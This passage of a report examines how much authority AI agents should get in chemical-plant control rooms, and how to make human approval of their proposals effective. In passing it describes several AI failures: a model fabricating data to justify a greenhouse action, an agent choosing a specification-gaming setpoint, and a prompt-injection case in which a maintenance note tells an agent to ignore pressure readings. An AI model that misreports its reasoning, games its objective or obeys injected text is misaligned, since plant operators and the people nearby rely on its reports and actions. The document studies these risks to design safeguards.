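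At the study's cost of $2.32 per 48-hour run, 30 simulated years with the main model would cost about $13,000. Making those years realistic would be harder than paying for them. They would need the right mixture of quiet weeks, minor upsets and rare emergencies, and they could include only the faults that someone had thought to program. A simulation of Reactor 6 in Louisville based on what its managers knew would have left out the decomposition reaction that destroyed the reactor.

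## Deciding which decisions stay with people

Even 30 simulated years would leave out the faults that nobody thought to program, so managers have to decide how much authority to give an agent without complete evidence. Some premises in the usual argument against full autonomy support tighter checks or fewer permitted commands rather than having a person approve every action.

### Testing the premises

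Language models make confident errors, although better models make fewer and fixed checks catch many of the rest. Human operators make confident errors too, so the risk of such errors is mainly a reason to check proposals from both models and operators in ways that don't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds.

Dangerous events are also rare, so there are few records of them to train or test on. The German chemical company Evonik said in November 2026 that operating history covers only a fraction of a plant's possible states, some of which have never occurred. Its engineers therefore simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. CISA notes that a model can also lose accuracy when the production process changes. A stronger general model might reason through an unfamiliar fault, but without examples of such faults, nobody can measure how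 often it would succeed.

Some of the harm a chemical plant can cause is permanent, and improving the model does not change that. Yet safety instrumented systems act on dangerous plants without human approval. Engineers accept this because each system can take only a few actions, all of which move the plant toward a state analyzed in advance. The possibility of permanent harm is therefore a reason to limit an agent's commands, and to require human approval when the agent needs a command whose worst result nobody could undo.

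Engineers also need to know why a system acted so that they can correct it. CISA warns that language models are often opaque and calls it an open question whether current explanation tools would be adequate for industrial plants. A model's written explanation is not enough, because it can be false. GPT-4o, while controlling a greenhouse, justified one action with historical data it had never received. Engineers may not be able to reproduce a decision either, because the model's output can vary from run to run and its provider may have withdrawn that version. Fixed checks help a little by recording which rules an action passed, but they don't record why the model chose it.

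Accountability is a matter of law and management, and even a more capable model couldn't lose a license, pay damages or go to prison. The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety." But a plant manager already answers for thousands of PID adjustments that nobody approved individually, because people chose the loops, tested them and can switch them off. An agent needs the same arrangement, with a named person who decided what it may do and had the information and power to refuse. CISA also recommends logging an AI system's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from those of people and other machines.

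Manipulation is a bigger problem for language models than for ordinary controllers. A PID loop takes numbers as input, so nobody can manipulate it with written instructions. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an instruction hidden in the data can change what it does, which is called prompt injection. Suppose an agent retrieves a contractor's maintenance note that contains an instruction to treat high readings from a certain pressure sensor as false. Whether the note is malicious or just out of date, the agent may dismiss a real rise in pressure. Developers can train models to resist such text but can't guarantee that the training will work. A simulation that starts from the measured pressure would reveal the danger, unless an attacker has also falsified the measurements.

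CISA prefers designs in which the plant's network sends data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. An attacker could still corrupt the agent's advice, but couldn't use the agent to move a valve.

Physical grounding does not stop an agent from pursuing the wrong aim. Suppose a product must be at least 99.0 percent pure, and its purity varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. An agent told to save steam might set the target at exactly 99.0 percent, because a purer product takes more heat. That target satisfies every mass and energy balance, but half of the product would fail the specification. With a target of 99.2 percent, which also satisfies the balances, only about 2 percent would fail.

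Engineers can add a rule about margins once they notice the problem, but conflicts between legitimate aims are harder to resolve. An agent cannot determine from measurements how much extra compressor wear is worth another ton of product, or how much a company should pay to cut its emissions. A better model may guess the managers' preferences more accurately, but the managers still have to decide what those preferences are.

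Stronger models and better grounding would remove much of the objection about confident errors, and part of the objections about rare events, missing explanations and manipulation. Some harm would still be permanent, someone would still have to answer for it, and someone would still have to choose the aims.

### What nine security agencies advise

In guidance that CISA published in December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments. They warned that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can give operators fabricated information.

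The agencies define safety as physical safety, but they don't say what counts as a safety decision. On a narrow reading, the sentence covers only protective functions such as interlocks. On a broad reading, it also covers the temperature setpoint of any reactor that can run away.

Other passages suggest a middle position. The agencies ask plant owners to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a ban. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. When they place language models mainly in business networks, they are describing typical use rather than setting a rule.

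They also recommend asking first whether an established technology would do the job. They advise owners who still want AI to test it away from the running plant and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. In its press release, the NSA (2025), one of the American agencies, summarizes the advice on control as keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions and having fail-safe mechanisms.

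All of this advice is voluntary. The nine agencies are security and law-enforcement bodies, not process-safety regulators, so their advice is more authoritative on manipulation than on running a reactor. It also predates the strongest models of late 2026, although most of it would apply equally to a better model.

### The case for giving agents more authority

The realistic alternative to an agent is a human operator, and experienced operators are becoming scarce. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Colin Hams of Honeywell, which makes control systems, says that about 40 percent of the industrial workforce will retire within a decade. He also says that performance varies by 10 to 25 percent between shifts, and that human factors contribute to 40 percent of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns. According to Hams, an operator can actively follow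 only three to five variables in an abnormal event, while manual interventions may rise from a few an hour to hundreds. Honeywell has a commercial interest in these figures, but they fit safety engineers' long-standing assumption that operators fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten.

That assumption sets a low standard. If an agent handled 29 realistic emergencies in a row without a mistake, we could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below one in ten. Proving that an agent is as reliable as a control loop would take decades of operation, but an agent that only takes over the response to alarms needs to be more reliable than people at that task.

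Few operators have seen the rarest faults. If a fault occurs on average once in 50 years at a unit, someone who works there for 30 years and is on shift a quarter of the time has a 14 percent chance of ever seeing it. An agent can retrieve accounts of the same fault at other plants, and its developers can rehearse the fault in simulation thousands of times.

Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. The vessel at Louisville burst 18 minutes after its vent valve stuck. If an agent had diagnosed the problem in two minutes and then waited 15 for a busy operator, one minute would have been left to act. Hams presents Honeywell's platform as a path toward fully autonomous operation, and its supporters can fairly complain that critics compare agents with an ideal, always alert operator.

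These arguments are persuasive where delay is the greater danger and engineers have already tested the response, such as cutting a reactor's feed, but they are weaker for the rest of an operator's job. Hams puts the cost of an unplanned outage at more than $2 million, so an agent that shuts down a healthy plant can quickly cancel the savings it brings. In Alhazmi's tests, agents intervened in most of the runs that needed no action.

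Operators can also get information that an agent lacks, such as the sound of a failing pump or the reading on a gauge outside, and CISA suggests training them to check AI output in such ways. An agent can relieve some of the overload without being given new authority. Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* uses language models on the plant's own computers to condense a flood of alarms into a short list with likely causes, and leaves the response to the operator.

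### What Honeywell tried at Borouge

Honeywell (2026) announced in June that it had demonstrated its Experion Cognition platform in a live trial at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where Borouge runs a petrochemical complex. Honeywell says the platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" but does not list the decisions it automated in the trial.

In the clearest example, from the preview in Control Global, the platform can automatically replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Graeme Laycock of Honeywell describes much the same function differently in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026). He says the system carries out changes that the user has approved, and that the user can pause it and review its proposed actions. Both descriptions could be correct if each plant chooses its own setting, but neither article gives the setting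 at Ruwais.

Replacing a sensor's reading is consequential because every controller that uses the sensor responds to the substitute. If the software wrongly flags a working thermometer as faulty, the calculated value that replaces its reading may hide real overheating from everything except the separate safety instrumented system.

The platform does use language models, though apparently not to choose control actions as the plant runs. A small language model reads the plant's written procedures beforehand and turns them into automated work instructions. If no procedure exists, the system interviews an engineer to work out the logic. Hams stresses that the platform does not generate these instructions "on the fly at runtime", because AI can hallucinate, and says the plant's own experts verify each situation before operators can use it.

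Other parts of the platform detect faults with fixed rules or with machine learning on past data. Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) also lists model predictive control and reinforcement learning among the techniques behind the platform's agents. *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, in the trade magazine Automation World, describes language models analyzing data in real time in a component called Operations Assistant, but their output there is advice to operators.

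The hardware normally sits at level 3 of the Purdue model and can run at level 2, closer to the equipment than the levels where CISA typically expects language models. It needs no internet connection, which removes one route for an attacker.

Honeywell's announcement omits the models' names, the length of the trial, the number of automated actions and how often operators overruled them. Indian Chemical News (2026) reports potential gains of up to 20 percent in efficiency, with 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs, but these are projections from a proof of concept, not measured savings. Honeywell also says the platform made predictions 5 to 10 minutes before alarms in "multiple pilots", but Automation World attributes that figure to pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. Without the number of false predictions, it is hard to judge how useful the warnings were.

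The Borouge trial is therefore evidence that a large producer will let software take some control-room actions by itself, but not that a language model can run a petrochemical plant.

In suppliers' announcements later in 2026, people stayed in charge. In November, Siemens released an agent that explains, checks and drafts control logic in an engineering environment separate from the running plant. Engineers approve all its results, and BASF is among the first companies to test it. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, Evonik uses simulation-trained models to recommend operating points, but an operator makes the final decision. The models cut steam use per unit of product by about 6 percent in the first applications. In October, the Fortune headline for *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the technology chief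 as saying that humans would run that system for now, though it manages buildings rather than reactors.

### Four years of machine control on one column

Reinforcement learning, another kind of AI, has already run part of a chemical plant without a person approving each move. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result and learns which actions score best. The trained controller reads measurements and outputs valve positions. It reads no text, so nobody can manipulate it with a written instruction, and it can move only the valves that engineers have connected to it.

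The Japanese automation company Yokogawa tested such a controller on a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separated substances with similar boiling points and used waste heat, and changes in the weather disturbed it. Operators set the valves by hand because PID loops and advanced process control had not worked. The controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, and all of the product met its specification.

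Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, got there:

1. The company chose a job that existing controllers did poorly. Operators were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.
2. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. If they couldn't explain its behavior, they retrained it.
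3. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The controller then took over the valves, within rule-based limits. The alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing. During its first year, the controller kept working through seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with manual control. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and the company had attributed no problems to the model.

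The steam figure comes from the companies themselves and applies to one column. Four years without a failure is also consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as one every 16 months. That uncertainty was acceptable because, as Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials emphasized, the controller was never the only protection.

A larger application followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) reported in October 2025 that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases. In initial results, use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, fell by 10 to 15 percent, and electricity use fell by about 5 percent. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

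These plants are good evidence against a rule that a person must approve every action of an AI system. They don't show that a language-model agent would be equally safe, because it has a far wider choice of actions and can respond to anything it reads. Operators can still use the same method with an agent, giving it one narrow job, having people approve each action for months, and only then letting it act within fixed limits. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that panelists from two companies that sell such systems likewise said at a June 2026 conference that AI would not replace process control systems or models based on physical laws.

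### What standards and laws require

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, a team analyzes the hazards and decides how much each protective function must reduce the risk. Safety integrity level 1 means a reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, level 2 by 100 to 1,000, and level 3 by 1,000 to 10,000. Engineers then specify the function, build it to the required level, validate it before the hazard is present, test it at regular intervals and review every change to it.

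The standard does not mention language models, but they would struggle to meet it. Even level 1 requires a controlled development process and evidence that the function fails less than once in ten demands. Engineers would also have to reassess the function whenever the provider changed the model. IEC 61508, the general standard that IEC 61511 builds on, also advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

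An agent that only adjusts setpoints belongs to the ordinary control system. Unless engineers build that system to the full standard, they may count on it to reduce a risk by at most a factor of ten, however well the agent performs in tests. The standard also allows a plant to keep running with a safety function bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures make up for the lost protection.

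Newer documents address AI directly but set few requirements so far. In 2024, ISO and the IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how far existing safety standards can cover it. It also discusses extra measures for the cases those standards can't cover. Technical reports don't set requirements, so the two bodies began work on a follow-up, TS 22440, that is meant to set them. CISA notes that international AI standards still mostly suit office IT rather than industrial control.

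The EU AI Act places its main obligations on "high-risk" systems. One of the two ways a system can enter that category is through the list of uses in Annex III. The entry for critical infrastructure, as adopted in 2024, covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not name chemical plants, so an agent in an ordinary one is not high-risk under this entry. A site that also supplies heat or power to the public might fall under it for that part of its business.

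An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover and that requires a third-party conformity assessment. Those laws include rules on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants. AI that protects a pressure vessel could therefore qualify.

Most plant agents probably won't count as having a safety function under the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimization or automation do not qualify.

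This test depends on the provider's stated purpose, but an agent sold to save steam can still write a dangerous setpoint. Suppliers should not rely on the stated purpose alone, because the explanation appears in a recital, which guides how the law is read but is not itself a rule, and the 2024 definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people.

The EU AI Act's rules for Annex III uses apply from December 2, 2027, and its rules for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. The Act does not require a person to approve each action of an industrial controller. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply are late, and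 only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), AI with a safety function in a machine now falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. A memo published by the Northern Ireland Assembly gives August 2, 2028 as the European Commission's deadline for adding the AI requirements to that regulation.

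The EU's Seveso III directive applies to a site with large quantities of dangerous substances regardless of how its software is classified, and requires the operator to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents.

### Assigning six decisions

None of these rules tells a manager which of an agent's everyday decisions need approval. A rough calculation helps. Approval is worth its cost when:

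p·q·L > C

Here p is the chance that a proposal is wrong after all the automatic checks, q is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer would catch, L is the loss if a wrong one goes ahead, and C is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose an operator's review of each proposal costs $5 in time and catches half of the errors. If a wrong purity setpoint costs $500 in reprocessed product, review is worth its cost only when more than 2 percent of proposals are wrong. A good model with good checks could be wrong less often than that, so it could reasonably act alone. If a wrongly bypassed interlock could cause a $100 million explosion, review is worth its cost unless the error rate is below one in 10 million. Showing that a model is that reliable would take about 30 million trials without an error. Putting a price on deaths is contentious, but a higher price would strengthen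 the case for review.

The loss from an error depends on how severe and how reversible its effects are, the burden of a review depends mainly on the time available, and the error rate depends on the quality of the checks. The table applies these criteria to an imaginary plant with a reactor and a distillation column.

| Decision | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | Time available | Quality of checks | Who decides |
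|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a shift report | A misleading record | Yes, by editing it | Hours | Good: the operator can compare it with the plant's log | Agent drafts, operator signs |
| Suggest the cause of an alarm | Operator follows a false lead | Yes, until someone acts on it | Minutes | Partial: several causes may fit the readings | Agent advises, operator decides |
| Move a purity setpoint within a tested range | Off-specification product | Yes, within hours | Minutes to hours | Good: range, rate limit and simulation | Agent, and the operator can stop it |
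| Cut the reactor's feed when cooling weakens | Lost production | Mostly | Minutes | Good, if engineers have tested the procedure | Agent may start the procedure, then informs the operator |
| Restart the reactor after an unexplained trip | Explosion | No | Hours | Weak: nobody knows the cause yet | Supervisor and process engineer; agent gathers evidence |
| Bypass an interlock | Explosion with a protection missing | No | Usually hours | Weak: the bypass itself removes a check | Authorized people, after a hazard analysis; agent has no such command |

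The feed cut is the most debatable entry. An agent that cuts the feed too readily wastes production, so it should be allowed to do so only by following a procedure that engineers have written and tested. Leaving the cut to an agent also works only if there are minutes to spare. The cooled tank at 360 K could pass its limit in less than half a minute, too fast for an agent or an operator, so fixed logic has to make that decision.

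Delaying the restart by an hour so that two people can examine the evidence does little harm compared with an explosion. The agent may have more information about similar trips than anyone on shift, but this trip may have had a cause that no document describes.

Some of these assignments can change with experience. A plant could begin by having operators approve every purity setpoint, as ENEOS Materials did with its valves, and drop the approval after months of good results. If the plant later switches feedstock, the tested range no longer applies, and operators should approve each change again until engineers repeat the tests.

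## Making human approval work

Approval reduces risk only if the operator rejects the agent's wrong proposals. The cost comparison for purity setpoints assumed that a reviewer catches half of them. In experiments on a simulated process, people caught between 26 and 95 percent of the system's wrong diagnoses, depending partly on whether they had already seen it make that kind of mistake.

### How often people accept a wrong diagnosis

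Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked unaided, and three groups had a program that diagnosed each fault. In one of those three groups, the program also carried out the whole response once the student confirmed it, so the student's role was close to that of a person approving an agent's proposal.

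The program diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 (43 percent) accepted the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had warned them to check. Of the 14 students who worked without the program, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake, so laziness explains only part of the result. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

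In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked each student what they had seen. Eleven had accepted a wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the necessary readings, but four of the five could not report them correctly. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low.

Over-reliance made the students a weak safeguard against the program's errors, but the program was still useful. On ordinary faults, students who had it were right almost every time, compared with about 91 percent of the time without it. If students miss 43 percent of its wrong diagnoses, the program improves average accuracy as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five (0.09/0.43 = 0.21).

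*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) found a higher error rate with a version of the same simulation. Of the 23 students, 17 accepted a false diagnosis, most without checking it fully. On earlier faults, those 17 had looked at 49 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 percent for the students who caught the error.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this uncritical reliance "misuse" of automation in 1997. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from a review of studies that it affects experts as well as novices. A fluent written argument for a wrong diagnosis might persuade even more people, but these experiments can't show that because none of them used a language model.

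### Alarm floods and lost skills

Operators review proposals while doing other work. A common industry definition of an alarm flood is more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analyzed the results of 87. One group had an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover.

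In two scenarios with few alarms, this group reacted and recovered faster than people who had only on-screen procedures. In the third, where a reactor was at risk of overheating during an alarm flood, the AI system did not significantly change the error rate. Prioritizing the alarms did reduce errors in the flood (p = 0.034), but that was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of those would look significant by chance.

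Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 participants on the same simulator in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. AI support again made people faster, but the plant ended up in about the same condition with or without it. The paper reports that people with AI support were less aware of the plant's situation in its results section, but more aware in its abstract. Eye tracking showed that some participants followed the suggestion box alone, while others compared it with the written procedure. CISA adds that an AI system's false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

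Approving proposals also gives operators less practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the unusual situations that need the most skill. Manzey and colleagues saw a small effect within one day. After two hours with the program that carried out the response, students controlled the system by hand slightly worse than before, while students who had carried out the actions themselves improved. Skill at diagnosing faults did not decline in any group.

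### Checkpoints and consultation

Rupprecht and colleagues recommend involving people in two ways. Agents can stop at fixed checkpoints and wait for a decision, or they can ask the user for guidance while they work. One surveyed system uses checkpoints to build piping diagrams, with a person inspecting each new section before the agents add the next. Two others take feedback on their suggestions as they work, and the quantum-chemistry system lets users guide it through a graphical interface. All four produce diagrams or calculations, so the reviewer can take as long as necessary.

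In a plant, consultation is most useful before the agent has settled on a diagnosis. The agent might ask whether anyone is working on the condenser, which the operator may know but the sensors can't show. The question also makes the operator think about the fault before seeing the agent's diagnosis. The approval checkpoint belongs just before the software writes a setpoint.

The Delft group says that output affecting safety-critical decisions should always require human approval, and gives the example of any system that interacts with the real world. Read literally, this covers every setpoint change. An agent that proposes one every five minutes would ask for approval 96 times in an eight-hour shift. If 1 percent of the proposals are wrong, the operator has to find about one error among the 96.

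Such conditions encourage over-reliance. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute some of it to automation working properly for long periods before its first failure. The laboratory evidence is mixed, since students in Manzey's second experiment accepted no more wrong diagnoses after 20 correct ones than after five. Still, 96 requests a shift would take up attention that the few risky ones need. For low-risk setpoints, the operator could approve a range and a maximum rate of change at the start of the shift, and the software would request approval again only when a proposal falls outside those limits.

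### What the approval screen should show

Suppose deposits have built up on a reactor's cooling surface. The reactor is at 362.5 K and warming by about 0.5 K a minute, and an alarm will sound at 365 K. The agent proposes cutting the feed by 10 percent. With invented figures, the screen could look like this:

| Item | Example | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Feed from 10.0 to 9.0 t/h | The present feed rate on the control display |
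| Balances | Heat: passed, 4.5 MW released and 4.9 MW removable. Composition: not checked, analyzer out of service | Coolant flow and temperatures |
| Simulated course | Temperature peaks at 364 K, then falls | Whether the real temperature follows the curve |
| Assumptions | Coolant stays at 25 °C; vent valve is open (commanded, position not measured) | A field operator can look at the valve |
| Doing nothing | Alarm in 5 minutes, automatic shutdown in about 20 | The temperature trend |
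| Time left | Decide within 2 minutes, or the alarm procedure applies | The clock |

Without the line on assumptions, the operator could easily miss the most dangerous error. A screen that showed only the valve's commanded position would have misled operators at Louisville, where the vent valve stayed shut.

The screen should also show how sure the system is. In the simulator that Abbas and colleagues used, one model recommends an exact valve setting and another calculates a plausible range. In the design they describe, the operator sees the exact setting only if it lies within that range, and otherwise sees only the range, so that a doubtful number doesn't look precise.

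Fault-diagnosis assistants built on the Tennessee Eastman process show how to present uncertainty about a cause. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, have a language model call a conventional classifier, which assigns a probability to each known fault. If the highest probability is at least 95 percent, the model reports that fault alone. If it is lower, the model consults several versions of the classifier and lists the main alternatives. (They also cite FaultExplainer, an earlier assistant that adds written explanations to the results of conventional fault detection.)

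For one sample, the assistant assigned a probability of about 30 percent to fault 15, 29 percent to fault 21 and 12 percent to fault 9. Fault 15 was wrong, but the true fault was among the alternatives. An operator who saw only "fault 15" would have been misled.

The answer then advised checking for symptoms of faults 15 and 21 without saying what they were. In the usual numbering, fault 15 is a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water and fault 21 is a stuck feed valve. A more useful answer would tell the operator to compare the cooling-water valve's commanded position with the coolant temperature, or the feed valve's with the feed flow. The screen should also indicate when a diagnosis has changed, because the first diagnosis from Alhazmi's agents was usually wrong.

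A language model rather than an operator graded the assistant's reports, and it gave this one five out of five. None of the language models tested exceeded a diagnostic accuracy of about 0.83, even with half marks for listing the true fault as an alternative. Liang and Sin attribute that limit to the classifiers. The 95 percent rule is also risky because a confident mistake reaches the operator with no alternatives listed.

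People can look at the right data and still not take it in. To guard against this, the approve button could stay inactive until the operator enters the reading that could disprove the diagnosis. In Manzey's second experiment, this would have made the students compare the low nitrogen flow with the normal flow that the diagnosis implied. The researchers did not test such a step, and it would take time that the operator may not have.

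### Five minutes before an alarm

With a five-minute warning, the shortest that Honeywell reported, the operator doesn't get 300 seconds to think. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to notice the warning and open the screen, and the plant needs 60 seconds to respond after approval. Each proposal takes 35 seconds for the model's reply, about the average on the heater rig, and 15 seconds to simulate. If the simulation rejects a proposal, the agent has to try again. After n proposals, the time left for review is:

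300 − 15 − 60 − 50·n = 225 − 50·n seconds

A 200-word screen takes a minute to read at 200 words a minute. Comparing two trends with the plant's instruments might take another 40 seconds, so a proper review would take 100 seconds.

| Proposals needed | Time left for review (s) | What fits into it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | Reading and both comparisons |
| 2 | 125 | The same, with 25 seconds to spare |
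| 3 | 75 | Reading, but neither comparison |
| 4 | 25 | About 80 of the 200 words |

From the third proposal on, approval is a formality. One unrelated alarm that takes 30 seconds to handle has the same effect after the second proposal. These conditions are realistic. In *OperAItor*, few first proposals passed the full simulation test, and a decision took about two minutes on average, which would leave 105 seconds for review.

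Software can do this subtraction and stop requesting approval when too little time remains. A response that engineers approved in advance can then start, or the operator can follow the ordinary alarm procedure. Limiting the agent to two proposals and shortening the text would also help.

Missing this deadline causes an alarm, but not necessarily an accident. If the plant has 20 minutes between the alarm and a hazard, the operator can let the alarm sound and use that time to review the proposal properly. If the hazard follows within a minute or two, the decision should not depend on human approval.

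### Testing whether approval still works

A high acceptance rate is a warning sign but proves little alone, because an operator should accept 99 percent of proposals if 99 percent are right. Mixing in deliberately wrong proposals, called seeded errors, makes the rate easier to interpret. If 2 percent of proposals are seeded errors and the operator accepts 99.5 percent of all proposals, the operator has caught at most a quarter of the seeded errors.

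Decision times can also indicate whether operators are checking proposals. An operator who approves a 200-word screen in five seconds has not read it, although an experienced operator may sometimes already know what it says. It is more worrying if decisions take no longer when the data contradict the proposal, as happened with the students who missed the wrong diagnosis.

Seeded errors may also make people more careful. In Manzey's second experiment, 9 of 44 students who had never seen the program fail accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen one earlier failure. The second group's trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more thoroughly throughout the two-hour session. Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic in their review, where they write that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. The results are compatible, since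 seeing a failure reduced wrong approvals without eliminating them, and nobody followed the students for months.

The errors that a plant deliberately introduces have to cover each of the agent's jobs. Bahner and colleagues trained some students with a program that occasionally missed a fault. When the program later missed another fault, 18 percent of these students overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of the others. But the training did not make them better at rejecting a false diagnosis. A plant should therefore include missed faults, wrong causes and outdated assumptions among the errors it introduces.

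In a running plant, a separate program must block every seeded proposal, even if the operator approves it, and should reveal the error straight away. Engineers should stop seeding during real disturbances. They should also count how often operators reject good proposals, since an operator who rejects everything would catch every seeded error.

Operators, like agents, must pass 29 tests in a row to establish a failure rate below one in ten at 95 percent confidence. With five approval requests a shift, one in 50 of them a planted test, that would take 290 shifts, so most of this testing has to happen on a training simulator.

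Operators can use the same simulator for drills without the agent. They should bring the process back to normal by hand, not just name the fault, because the students lost skill in control rather than diagnosis. Some drills should remove the agent halfway through a disturbance, so that the operator has to work out which of the agent's changes have already taken effect.

The plant also needs a fallback that operators can start with one command. It should cancel pending proposals, stop the agent from writing setpoints and leave the PID loops or MPC system holding tested values. Managers should decide in advance when to use it, such as when operators catch less than a set share of seeded errors. If that happens, the agent can still give advice, but engineers should no longer count approval as a safeguard for any command that could cause serious harm if it were wrong.
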